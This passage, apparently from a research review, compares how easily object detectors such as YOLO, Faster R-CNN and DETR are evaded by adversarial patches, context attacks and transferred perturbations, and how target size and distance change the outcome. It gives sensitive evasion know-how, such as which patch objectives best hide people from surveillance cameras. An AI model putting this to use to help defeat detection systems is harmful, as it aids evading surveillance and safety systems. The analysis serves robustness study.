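So Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they examined in October 2017, but their result did not show that detectors were safe. Physical attacks on detectors work, though they need large, visible changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another successful attack on Faster R-CNN, says that a person would probably notice its patterns. The changes must be large partly because a camera has to be able to capture them, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022).

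Another doubt about the threat is whether attackers would bother with visible changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a sign or knocking it down takes less effort and skill than altering it to fool a detector. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection is weaker for a person facing a surveillance camera, since a guard may ignore an odd print on someone's clothes but would notice a bag over their head.

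### Hiding people: the 2019 patch

People are harder to hide with a single pattern than stop signs because they vary in clothing, build, pose and background, and have no fixed place for a patch. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made the first well-known attempt, using a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body.

The researchers attacked YOLOv2, which calculates confidence by multiplying objectness by the class probability. They computed one patch to lower objectness, one to lower the class score, and one to lower the product of the two. They then pasted each patch into photographs from the Inria pedestrian dataset and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4.

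| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own output on the unaltered images as the correct answer, so the table leaves out anyone the detector missed in those images. The 100% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that YOLOv2 found everyone. The best patch hid about 74% of the people it had found.

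Part of that effect needs no computed pattern. The noise patch, which also covers part of the body, hid 13% of people, so the optimisation accounts for about 61 percentage points beyond that. (A plain grey patch would be a cleaner test of the cover alone.)

Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector swap the label "person" for another. One patch computed to lower the product of the class score and objectness came to look like a teddy bear, which is a class in the COCO data used to train the detector. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to a detector that had never learned that class. Lowering objectness alone avoided this problem.

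In the photographs where the patch failed, it was off the centre of the person, and the optimisation had only placed it at the centre. On video, holding the printed patch in the right position also seemed important. Thys and colleagues reported that the printed patch worked "quite well", but gave no success rate for it. They also said their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, again without figures.

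*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes later attacks that use patterns on T-shirts and other clothing, which leave the wearer's hands free. It also describes Universal Physical Camouflage, which computes several patches directly against Faster R-CNN, including ones for the face, arms and legs. The weak transfer in 2019 therefore gives little assurance about a patch designed to attack Faster R-CNN. Other researchers moved from flat patches to textures that cover a whole object because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a flat patch works only from certain angles.

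The newer detectors YOLO11 and YOLO26 have no objectness score, so an attacker would have to lower the "person" score instead, which was the least effective of the three options against YOLOv2. These models use the class score both to detect objects and to classify them, so an attack on it may behave differently, and the YOLOv2 result doesn't show that they are more robust. The 26.46% figure is best treated as a result for a detector from 2016.

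### Patterns that never touch the target

An attacker may also be able to hide a target by changing its surroundings, without altering or covering the target itself. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested this on YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top-left corner of each image, and used only images where the patch did not overlap any object of the class under attack.

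A patch computed for each image and placed in one corner lowered mAP on PASCAL VOC from 76.04% to 55.42%. White and random-noise patches in the same corner did not lower mAP (76.33% and 76.20%). The drop varied widely between classes. AP fell from 75% to 41% for aeroplanes and from 76% to 60% for people, but only from 76% to 71% for dining tables.

A patch can lower mAP without hiding any object, by attracting false boxes to itself, so Saha and colleagues left out false alarms that overlapped the patch. They also kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.005, so the fall in AP could understate the share of targets missed at a working threshold of 0.25.

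A single patch per class was enough to weaken detection on images that weren't used to compute it, lowering mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. On street scenes from the KITTI driving benchmark, AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

The best evidence that context was responsible comes from a modified YOLOv2 whose later layers could not combine neighbouring cells. Each prediction then depended on a much smaller part of the image, and the corner patch stopped working. mAP was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it. The modified detector was also about 17 points less accurate on ordinary images, so the attack exploits context that also helps the detector find objects.

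Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, studied what an attacker might gain by altering an object other than the one the detector is meant to miss. In their example, someone sticks a pattern on a bench so that a self-driving car misses a stop sign. The attacker can say that the pattern is art, and the authorities would struggle to prove otherwise. Li and Shafto call this intent obfuscation.

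They tested it on three grid detectors (YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet) and two proposal detectors (Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several rounds). In each COCO image, they randomly picked two non-overlapping objects that the detector had found correctly. They altered the pixels of one and checked whether the detector still found the other, the target. The attack tried to make the target vanish, change its label, or raise the detector's errors across the whole image without aiming at any one object.

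All three forms worked at least some of the time on every detector. Success rates rose when

- the detector had been less confident about the target,
- the altered object was larger (except when the aim was a wrong label on Faster R-CNN),
- the two objects were closer together, and
- the software spent more steps on computing the change.

Li and Shafto then deliberately chose targets with a confidence below 0.5, altered objects larger than a quarter of the image, and gaps between the two of less than a quarter of the way across it. When all three conditions held, the vanishing attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. On the other three detectors, the unaimed attack did best, at over 60%. It is harder to tell from that figure how often targets were hidden, because the unaimed attack can also succeed by moving the target's box or changing its label.

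In another experiment, the attack altered a square region next to the target instead of a real object. When the square was more than half as long as the image and the gap between it and the target was under 5%, the vanishing attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on YOLOv3 and SSD. For most combinations of detector and attack, altering a real object was less effective than altering an arbitrary region of similar size and distance from the target. An attacker who alters a real object to have an innocent explanation is therefore usually less likely to succeed.

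These were digital, white-box attacks, and the most successful ones altered far more of the image than Saha's corner patch did. A square half as long and half as wide as the image covers a quarter of it, much more than a person down the street could carry. A pattern that disturbs context may also make the attack easier to detect. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) detects attacks by looking for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and generally does better in scenes with more objects.

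The effect of the detector's initial confidence in the target is probably the most relevant finding for small and partly hidden targets, which often have low confidence scores before any attack. However, target size was not among the ten factors that Li and Shafto tested.

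## Are grid detectors easier to evade than proposal detectors?

Early results suggested that grid detectors are easier to evade, but the patterns tested had been computed on YOLOv2, a grid detector, which gave Faster R-CNN, a proposal detector, an advantage. Thys and colleagues' patches hid people from YOLOv2 but transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues' stop signs fooled YOLOv2 more often than they fooled Faster R-CNN outdoors.

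Later studies compare grid and proposal detectors on more equal terms and don't show that either is generally easier to evade. Attackers with full access to the model have had somewhat more success against YOLO models, which are grid detectors, than against Faster R-CNN, a proposal detector. But attacks computed on a different detector have often been more effective against Faster R-CNN. Most of the difference disappears when the detectors share a backbone and similar training.

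### Attacks with full access to the detector

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* compares five detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. The attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031. The paper tests two attacks, one meant to cause errors of any kind and one meant to make the detector miss objects.

| Detector | mAP, no attack | mAP, any error | mAP, vanishing |
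|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 83.43% | 0.56% | 0.32% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 71.84% | 0.43% | 0.36% |
| SSD, 300-pixel input | 76.11% | 0.86% | 5.54% |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | 79.83% | 0.74% | 6.23% |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37% | 2.64% | 0.14% |

Faster R-CNN did best against one attack and worst against the other, but every detector failed almost completely, so the differences are too small to rank them. A weaker attack, with a smaller limit on pixel changes, might have revealed larger differences.

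The same study includes an attack, RAP, on the region proposal network alone. RAP lowers the objectness of the proposals and shifts their boxes. It reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37% to 4.78%, so an attacker can defeat a proposal detector by targeting only its first stage.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several published attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. They used all 5,000 COCO validation images and allowed each attack ten steps. The table gives the share of mAP that each detector lost.

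| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, any error | 56% | 59–60% |
| TOG, vanishing | 31% | 39% |
| EBAD, wrong labels | 22% | 22% |
| DPatch, a patch | 6% | 4% |
| DPAttack, scattered patches | 20% | 15% or 23% |

The last YOLOv3 entry has two values because the published figures conflict. Nguyen and colleagues report a loss of 22.68%, but they also report that mAP fell from 52.8% to 45.0%, which is a loss of 14.8%. With the larger value YOLOv3 is the easier target, and with the smaller one Faster R-CNN is. (The two values for the first attack have a similar cause but don't affect the order.)

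The vanishing attack is the closest to evasion, and it cost YOLOv3 8 percentage points more than Faster R-CNN. However, the attack was much weaker in these tests than in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, where it cut YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 54.16% to 0.41% with a slightly tighter limit on pixel changes. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite the attack for different software and warn that their results may differ from the original ones. The gap between the two detectors may therefore be due more to the attack's implementation than to the detectors themselves.

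Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested patches on people against seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. Like Thys and colleagues, they scored each detector against its own output on clean images, so mAP starts at 100%. With a patch computed for the detector being tested, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell to 28.40% on the Inria pedestrian photographs, while the YOLO models fell to between 0.89% (YOLOv2) and 18.87% (YOLOv4). On COCO, Faster R-CNN fell to 8.31%, which was lower than YOLOv4's 11.25% but higher than the other six YOLO models.

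Yan and colleagues also tried five older attack methods on the Inria photographs. Faster R-CNN kept a higher mAP than every YOLO model under four of them. Two YOLO models kept a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN under the fifth, Universal Physical Camouflage, which was designed against Faster R-CNN. This would be expected if the other four methods were better suited to attacking YOLO, but one exception is weak evidence, and Universal Physical Camouflage was the least effective of the five methods against every detector.

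Faster R-CNN's advantage may also come from how much of the image each feature covers. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack, and point out that Faster R-CNN's features draw on a smaller part of the image than YOLOv4's. A patch therefore affects fewer of them. This explanation fits Saha and colleagues' finding that a corner patch stopped working once YOLOv2 could no longer combine neighbouring cells. But the area a feature covers depends on the network's layers, so a grid detector could have the same protection.

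### Attacks computed on another detector

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* also tested how well the attack that aims for any error transfers between all five detectors. Each entry below is the share of mAP lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Attack computed on | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD, 300 | SSD, 512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
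| YOLOv3, Darknet | – | 16% | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 11% | – | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| SSD, 300 | 32% | 40% | – | 51% | 25% |
| SSD, 512 | 33% | 36% | 24% | – | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 5% | 0% | 2% | – |

Attacks transferred much better from grid detectors to Faster R-CNN than in the other direction. Attacks computed on grid detectors reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 12% to 47%, while attacks computed on Faster R-CNN reduced the grid detectors' mAP by at most 5%. In three of the four rows where the attack came from a grid detector, Faster R-CNN lost more than any other detector in the row. So Faster R-CNN seemed slightly harder to attack when the attacker had full access to the detector, but it was not harder to attack without that access.

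Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on seven detectors with 500 COCO images. They used EBAD, an attack that tries to make detectors mislabel objects, so the losses don't measure how many objects the detectors left unmarked. RetinaNet and FCOS are grid detectors, and GLIP is guided by language. The last column comes from a separate test on the full 5,000 images, which used random noise with the same maximum size as the attack.

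| Detector | Backbone | Attack computed on it | Average of attacks computed on the other six | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | MobileNet | 43.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 14.9% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
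| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 7.9% | 5.5% |

All four grid detectors lost more accuracy than Faster R-CNN under white-box attacks, which are computed on the detector being attacked, though for FCOS the difference was less than one percentage point. Under transferred attacks, which are computed on other detectors, only RetinaNet lost more than Faster R-CNN. The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 lost the most under white-box attack and the least under transferred attacks. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks doesn't predict robustness to transferred ones.

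Three of the six transferred attacks on each ResNet-50 detector came from another detector with the same backbone, which may have raised the averages. Attacks computed on GLIP avoid this problem because no other detector in the table uses its backbone. Under these attacks, Faster R-CNN lost 8.8%, RetinaNet 8.4%, DETR 7.5%, FCOS 5.9% and the two YOLOv3 models 4.9% and 4.2%. The six detectors rank in exactly the same order under random noise, so much of Faster R-CNN's apparent weakness to transferred attacks may be a general sensitivity to disturbed pixels.

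An attacker can target several detector designs at once. Nguyen and colleagues computed attacks on groups of detectors and tested them on 23 models. When they expanded a group from two detectors (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) to four (adding FCOS and SSD), every detector outside the group of four lost more mAP. For a version of Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone, the loss rose from 15% to 23%.

The 2026 patch study also tested transfer, but its text and table disagree about which axis lists the detector under attack. According to the text, Faster R-CNN was the hardest to fool, keeping 32% to 44% of its mAP on the Inria photographs against patches computed on YOLO models. According to the table's labels, those figures describe YOLO models facing a patch computed on Faster R-CNN. The text is more plausible, because the table's labels would mean that a patch computed on YOLOv2 fooled every other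 detector better than that detector's own patch did. The result is still weak evidence, since swapping the axes reverses it.

### Forty-eight detectors in a simulator

Researchers can't photograph the same street twice under identical conditions, which makes physical attacks hard to compare. *PADetBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using CARLA, a driving simulator. It applies 20 published attack patterns, eight to simulated vehicles and twelve to simulated people, and tests 48 detectors, all trained on COCO. Each attack has 7,200 images, which cover 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera elevations, 8 viewing directions, 5 distances and 3 locations.

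The benchmark reuses the patterns from the original attacks instead of computing new ones for each detector, so for most of the 48 detectors it tests how well patterns transfer from other detectors.

The strongest vehicle attack, ACTIVE, covers the vehicle's surface and reached success rates above 70%, measured by the fall in recall, while others stayed below 20%. Most attacks on people also stayed below 20%, and some rates were negative, meaning detectors found people more easily with the pattern than without it. *PADetBench* identifies the YOLO series, RTMDet and EfficientNet as robust grid detectors, and DDQ as the most robust detection transformer.

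The benchmark publishes scores that can be averaged to compare detector families, though it doesn't rank the families itself. The table uses a vehicle detection score from 0 to 1.

| Group | Number of detectors | Plain vehicle | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO series and RTMDet | 6 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Other grid detectors | 19 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Two-stage detectors | 15 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
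| Detection transformers | 6 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| RetinaNet with a transformer backbone | 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

By this measure, grid detectors were harder to evade, the opposite of what the early studies suggested. The YOLO series and RTMDet account for much of the lead. Without them, the gap between grid and two-stage detectors under ACTIVE is only 0.07.

The random pattern is a control, like Thys and colleagues' noise patch. For the first four groups, it lowered scores by more than half as much as ACTIVE did. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 0.77 on plain vehicles to 0.38 with the random pattern and 0.14 with ACTIVE. Four of the eight vehicle attacks lowered its score less than the random pattern did.

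The order of the families can also change with the choice of score. PADetBench publishes a second, more lenient score, on which most detectors come close to 1 for plain vehicles. Under ACTIVE, all 25 grid detectors average 0.75 on that score, the six detection transformers 0.74 and the two-stage detectors 0.51. One transformer, DAB-DETR, fell from 0.84 to 0.19 on the stricter score but only from 0.98 to 0.93 on the lenient one. It may still have been drawing a box around the vehicle, but with low confidence or among many false alarms. Whether an operator would then see the vehicle depends on the confidence threshold.

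### Comparing detectors with the same backbone

Grid and proposal detectors in these studies often differ in more than the number of stages. In PADetBench, the YOLO models and RTMDet were trained for 300 to 500 passes over the data, whereas many of the others were trained for 12. The YOLO models also have their own backbones, so their lead could come from the backbone, the longer training or the grid design.

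A fairer comparison uses only the PADetBench detectors that combine a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid with the 12-pass schedule. That leaves 14 grid detectors and 6 that use a region proposal network. (The 14 include the benchmark's "Libra R-CNN", which PADetBench lists as two-stage although its configuration file is for a version of RetinaNet.)

| Share of the plain-vehicle score kept | Grid | Proposal |
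|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE, all detectors with PADetBench's labels | 54% | 38% |
| ACTIVE, matched detectors | 39% | 31% |
| Average of eight attacks, matched detectors | 64% | 59% |

Matching the detectors halves the gap between grid and proposal detectors under ACTIVE, and the gap over all eight vehicle attacks is about 5 percentage points. Changing the backbone can change a detector's score by more than that. Under ACTIVE, Faster R-CNN scored 0.14 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 0.29 with HRNet on the same training schedule. With a larger backbone and twice the training, it scored 0.49, higher than most of the grid detectors. RetinaNet also improved, from 0.35 with ResNet-50 to 0.49 with a small transformer backbone.

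Nguyen and colleagues' results allow an even more closely matched comparison, because they include one proposal detector and two grid detectors with the same ResNet-101 backbone. None of the three was used to compute the attacks, although smaller versions of them were used for some. Each cell gives the mAP loss for all targets, then for small ones. The two figures use different IoU rules, so each should be compared only with its counterpart in the same row.

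| Attack computed on | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 15.1% / 27.2% | 15.5% / 28.0% | 14.7% / 25.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS, SSD | 23.3% / 33.0% | 23.1% / 35.0% | 24.3% / 33.3% |
| YOLOv3, GLIP | 12.2% / 27.2% | 12.5% / 26.3% | 11.5% / 22.7% |

Over all targets, the shares of mAP lost by the three detectors differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the number of stages matters little, at least for faint changes to every pixel that were made using another detector. It doesn't cover printed patches or white-box attacks.

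Sharing a backbone does not guarantee that an attack will transfer well from one detector to another. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Faster R-CNN and both SSD models use VGG16, yet the SSD models lost only 0% and 2% of their mAP to the main attack computed on Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues found that a shared backbone generally helped transfer, but not reliably. Under an attack computed on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet lost 19%, while FCOS and DETR lost only about 7% each, although all four use ResNet-50.

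UEA, another attack in the 2020 comparison, is designed to corrupt the backbone's features, so it should transfer best between detectors that share a backbone. UEA computed on Faster R-CNN reduced mAP by 38% and 40% on the two SSD models, which share Faster R-CNN's backbone, but by 38% and 56% on the two YOLOv3 models, which have different backbones. UEA also changed pixels by up to 0.343, eleven times the limit for the main attack, which is probably the larger reason it transferred well.

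### Input resolution

Input resolution can change an attack's result even when the detector stays the same. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* computed an attack on Faster R-CNN at 600 × 600 pixels and then resized the attacked images before running the detector again.

| Input size | mAP, no attack | mAP, main attack | mAP, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 | 65.33% | 50.15% | 58.45% |
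| 500 × 500 | 68.00% | 15.07% | 56.96% |
| 600 × 600 | 67.37% | 2.64% | 4.78% |
| 800 × 800 | 67.76% | 3.86% | 50.12% |

Halving the image size removed most of the main attack's effect. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, including much of the attack's pattern. Enlarging it preserves more of that detail. RAP, the attack on the region proposal network, lost most of its effect even at 500 pixels.

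Input size may also explain part of the transfer results. The attack computed on the 300-pixel SSD reduced the 512-pixel version's mAP by 51%, but the attack computed on the 512-pixel version reduced the 300-pixel version's mAP by only 24%, even though the two models have the same design and backbone. This study gave a grid detector 416-pixel images and a proposal detector 600-pixel images, so its results can't show that a difference between them is due to design alone.

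### Detection transformers

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) adapted three well-known attacks on image classifiers to four versions of DETR. They tested them on 5,000 images from COCO and 1,871 from the KITTI driving benchmark. Even these basic attacks were effective with white-box access, and the researchers describe DETR and older detectors as similarly vulnerable. Like EBAD, the attacks aimed to change labels, so the results don't directly show how often DETR would fail to detect an object.

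Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the fall in AP on the new detector by the fall on the one used to compute the attack. If an attack lowers AP by 40 points on the DETR version used to compute it and by 30 points on another version, the transfer rate is 0.75. They found high transfer among the four DETR versions but limited transfer to Faster R-CNN. The four versions differ only in their backbones and in one setting for the final backbone stage, so high transfer between them is unsurprising.

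In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, DETR lost only 8.0% of its mAP to an attack computed on DETR itself, the smallest white-box loss of their seven detectors. But it lost nearly as much, 7.9%, to attacks computed on the other six, and the attack computed on DETR reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP slightly more, by 9.0%. Access to DETR's parameters had barely helped the attacker, which suggests that EBAD was poorly suited to DETR. Since Nazeri and colleagues did substantial damage with simpler methods, the 8.0% loss is weak evidence that DETR is robust.

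Transformer detectors varied widely under ACTIVE in PADetBench. The original DETR scored 0.05, the lowest of all 48 detectors, down from 0.64 on plain vehicles. DDQ, a later transformer with the same ResNet-50 backbone, scored 0.46, higher than most two-stage models.

An attacker can also attack the attention step directly. According to Nazeri and colleagues, Lovisotto and colleagues showed that a patch designed to disrupt attention badly degraded DETR. This is consistent with the earlier example in which something elsewhere in the scene drew attention away from the target. The result doesn't carry over to detectors without an attention step.

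GLIP and Grounding DINO, two newer detectors guided by language, lost only 4% to 9% to attacks computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, while the larger versions of Faster R-CNN lost 14% to 15%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer designs and larger training sets may explain the difference. But when they used a small version of GLIP to help compute the attack, that version's loss rose from 7% to 13%, about as much as Faster R-CNN lost to the same attack.

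### What the comparisons leave open

Most of these tests measure mAP, which doesn't separate missed targets from other errors. Confidence thresholds also differ between systems. The Faster R-CNN model in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses 0.70 by default, while the YOLO26 demonstration uses 0.25. None of the studies compares how many targets the two families miss at the same false-alarm rate.

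It therefore remains unclear whether a lenient first stage helps proposal detectors. The matched results give little sign of such an advantage, and RAP shows that the first stage can itself be the weak point. None of these comparisons reports whether the first stage kept any proposal on a missed target.

Evidence on small or partly hidden targets is especially scarce. Of the comparisons here, only the one by Nguyen and colleagues splits results by target size, and none splits them by how much of the target is visible. In the matched test, small targets had the highest losses on all three detectors, and no detector family had consistently lower losses on them. RetinaNet did worst in two of the three rows and Faster R-CNN in the other.

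## How does the target's size or distance change the outcome?

Detectors miss many small targets even when nobody is trying to evade them. A tester therefore needs to know how often a detector misses targets of a given size without an attack before judging how many more misses the attack causes.

### Small targets without an attack

Some of the difficulty with small targets comes from how evaluators match boxes. Suppose a detector predicts a box of the right size but places it 4 pixels too far right and 4 pixels too low. Its IoU is 0.39 with a 16 × 16 target and 0.88 with a 128 × 128 one. The usual rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so the evaluator records the small target as missed and the large one as found.

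For a square target of side *s* and a shift of *d* in both directions, the two boxes share a square of side *s* − *d*, so

IoU = (*s* − *d*)² / (2*s*² − (*s* − *d*)²)

The intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes stays at 0.5 or above only while the offset *d* is at most about 18% of the target's side length *s*. The predicted box can be off by 23 pixels both horizontally and vertically on the 128-pixel target, but by less than 3 on the 16-pixel one. A guard would still see a misplaced box, and so would notice some of the small targets that a benchmark counts as missed.

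A more distant target also gives the detector less information, because its width and height in pixels are inversely proportional to its distance and its area falls with the square of the distance. If a wide-angle camera that records 1,920 × 1,080 pixels shows a person 3 metres away as 200 × 600 pixels, the same person at 30 metres fills 20 × 60 pixels, or 1% of the earlier area. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide for the detector reduces the person to about 7 × 20 pixels, which is narrower than one cell of a stride-8 grid.

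Small targets also give the network fewer positions to learn from. A 16 × 16 pixel target contains four cell centres at stride 8, one at stride 16 and at most one at stride 32. YOLO26's training software can select up to ten positions per object, but at most six qualify for this target. A 128 × 128 target contains 336. Proposal detectors can have a similar problem. The smallest anchors in the original Faster R-CNN measure 128 × 128 pixels, so their IoU with a 16 × 16 target is at most 0.016, far below the 0.7 that normally makes an anchor a positive example. The target gets a positive example only because a fallback rule accepts the best-matching anchor, however poor the match.

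*YOLO-SOD*, a study of face detection from dashboard cameras, points out that grid detectors have more trouble with small faces when several are crowded together, with their centres in the same or neighbouring cells.

Benchmark scores show the combined effect of size and distance. *GLH*, a study of attacks on digital images, reports COCO results for YOLOR-CSP, a 2021 grid detector. Without an attack, the detector's AP was 32.9% for small objects, 54.4% for medium ones and 63.0% for large ones. Its overall AP was 49.2%, compared with 57.5% for the largest YOLO26 model, so current detectors probably do better on small objects too.

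Small targets can be more common on security cameras than in COCO, where they make up 41% of objects. *A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage* describes surveillance footage with 9,174 labelled objects. Of these, 6,976 (76%) were small by COCO's definition and none was large, because the cameras covered wide areas.

### Less to suppress, but fewer pixels to do it with

A small target's score often starts near the detection threshold, as it did for the person behind the car, so an attack doesn't have to lower it as much. YOLO26 computes scores on an unbounded scale before applying the sigmoid, and a threshold of 0.25 is −1.1 on that scale. To get below it, an attack has to lower the unbounded score by 3.3 for a near person who scores 0.90 after the sigmoid, but by only 0.5 for a distant person who scores 0.35.

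*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) provides indirect evidence that this margin matters. Raising the threshold reduces every target's margin. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack's success rate against a small YOLO26 model from 40.7% to 67.9%. Against the smaller of two Grounding DINO models, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 81.2%. This test varied the threshold and not the target's size, so it doesn't show that small targets are easier to hide.

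A patch on a distant target has few pixels. A square patch half as wide as the person has 10,000 pixels when the person fills 200 × 600 pixels, but only 100 when the person fills 20 × 60. It covers about 8% of the person's bounding box in both cases, so greater distance reduces the detail in the pattern but not the share of the box it covers.

*Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, by Cheng, Hu and colleagues, explains that a distant patch loses detail inside the camera. A filter in front of the sensor slightly blurs the incoming light, and each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it. When the patch is far away, one element may average several differently coloured parts of the pattern, so only broad areas of colour survive.

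Air also scatters light, which shifts a distant object's colours towards that of the sky. At a distance *d*, the share of the original colour that remains is e^(−*βd*), where *β* is larger in hazier air. If visibility is 10 kilometres, meaning that contrast falls to 2% at that distance, the air removes less than 2% of a pattern's contrast at 40 metres but about 83% at 4,500 metres. For a street camera in clear weather, blur therefore matters much more than haze.

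Let *m* be how far the target's score is above the threshold without the attack, and *p* how much the attack lowers that score, both on the unbounded scale. The detector misses the target when *p* is larger than *m*. Both *p* and *m* tend to shrink with distance. A patch works best close to the camera if *p* shrinks faster, and better farther away if *m* shrinks faster. Once *m* falls below zero, the detector misses the target even without a patch.

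### Attacks added after the camera

Researchers can study the margin almost on its own by attacking the digital image, because distance then removes no detail from the pattern.

*GLH* reports YOLOR-CSP's recall by size band under several white-box attacks. These include projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that here changes each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels, and the study's own method, which concentrates its changes on the objects. The table shows the strongest version of that method.

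| COCO size band | Recall, no attack | Recall, PGD | Share lost | Recall, GLH | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.8% | 30.7% | 40% | 5.8% | 89% |
| Medium | 72.7% | 57.4% | 21% | 19.9% | 73% |
| Large | 81.0% | 70.3% | 13% | 34.9% | 57% |

Under PGD, small objects lost about three times as large a share of their recall as large objects did, which is what a smaller margin would produce. This is the most direct evidence on size in this section, because the other studies don't report misses by size band.

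Two features of the test weaken the conclusion. COCO's recall depends partly on how tightly the boxes fit, so an attack can lower recall just by loosening the boxes, which affects small objects most. *GLH* also has no random-noise control for each size band, so small objects might lose more recall under any disturbance, not only one designed to deceive the detector.

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO varied the distance to the target. They used infrared daytime videos of nine vehicles, most of them military, driving in circles at set distances from the camera. The detector was a YOLOv3 model with an 800 × 800 input, trained on the same collection of videos. They computed a single faint perturbation for the whole frame, using only the videos from 1,500 metres, and then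 applied it to the videos from the other distances.

| Distance | mAP, no attack | mAP, attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The attack worked at every distance tested, including distances that weren't used to compute it. The median mAP loss in the table is 90%, although the paper's abstract gives a figure above 95%. Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by less than 1% on average, and a shuffled version of the perturbation lowered it by 16%, so most of the effect came from the pattern's arrangement.

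The share of mAP lost to the attack doesn't rise or fall steadily with distance. It was highest at 4,000 and 4,500 metres, which fits the idea of a shrinking margin, but at 4,500 metres mAP was already low before the attack. The attack lowered mAP by 0.77 at the shortest distance and by 0.10 at the longest, so the percentage alone would make the attack look most harmful where it lowered mAP least.

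Part of the decline at long range could also come from confusion between similar vehicles, because the detector had to name each vehicle's type.

### Printed patches at increasing distance

A printed patch loses detail as it moves away from the camera, and in tests on people it became less effective. *MVPatch* (2023) compared four patches in 3,984 photographs taken at distances of 1 to 4 metres. Two worked best at 1 metre, with success rates of 71.67% and 63.46%, and the other two worked best at 2 metres. All four became less effective beyond those distances. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports lower success at 5–7 metres than at 2–4 metres, and Yan and colleagues found their patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.

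In the printed-patch test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the detector's AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. A person normally becomes harder to detect with distance, so the rise suggests that distance weakened the patch more than it hurt detection of the person. But someone right in front of a camera doesn't fit in the frame, which could lower AP at short range even without a patch.

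All of these distances are short. With the example camera, a person 10 metres away still fills 60 × 180 pixels in the full frame, which is a large target by COCO's definition. The tests therefore show patches becoming less effective on large and medium targets, but provide little evidence about small ones.

Cheng and colleagues studied longer distances, up to about 40 metres. They found that earlier patterns did poorly at medium and long range partly because researchers had optimised them on unrealistic images. To simulate a distant patch, the researchers had only shrunk the pattern digitally, without adding the blurring and colour changes that a camera and the air would cause.

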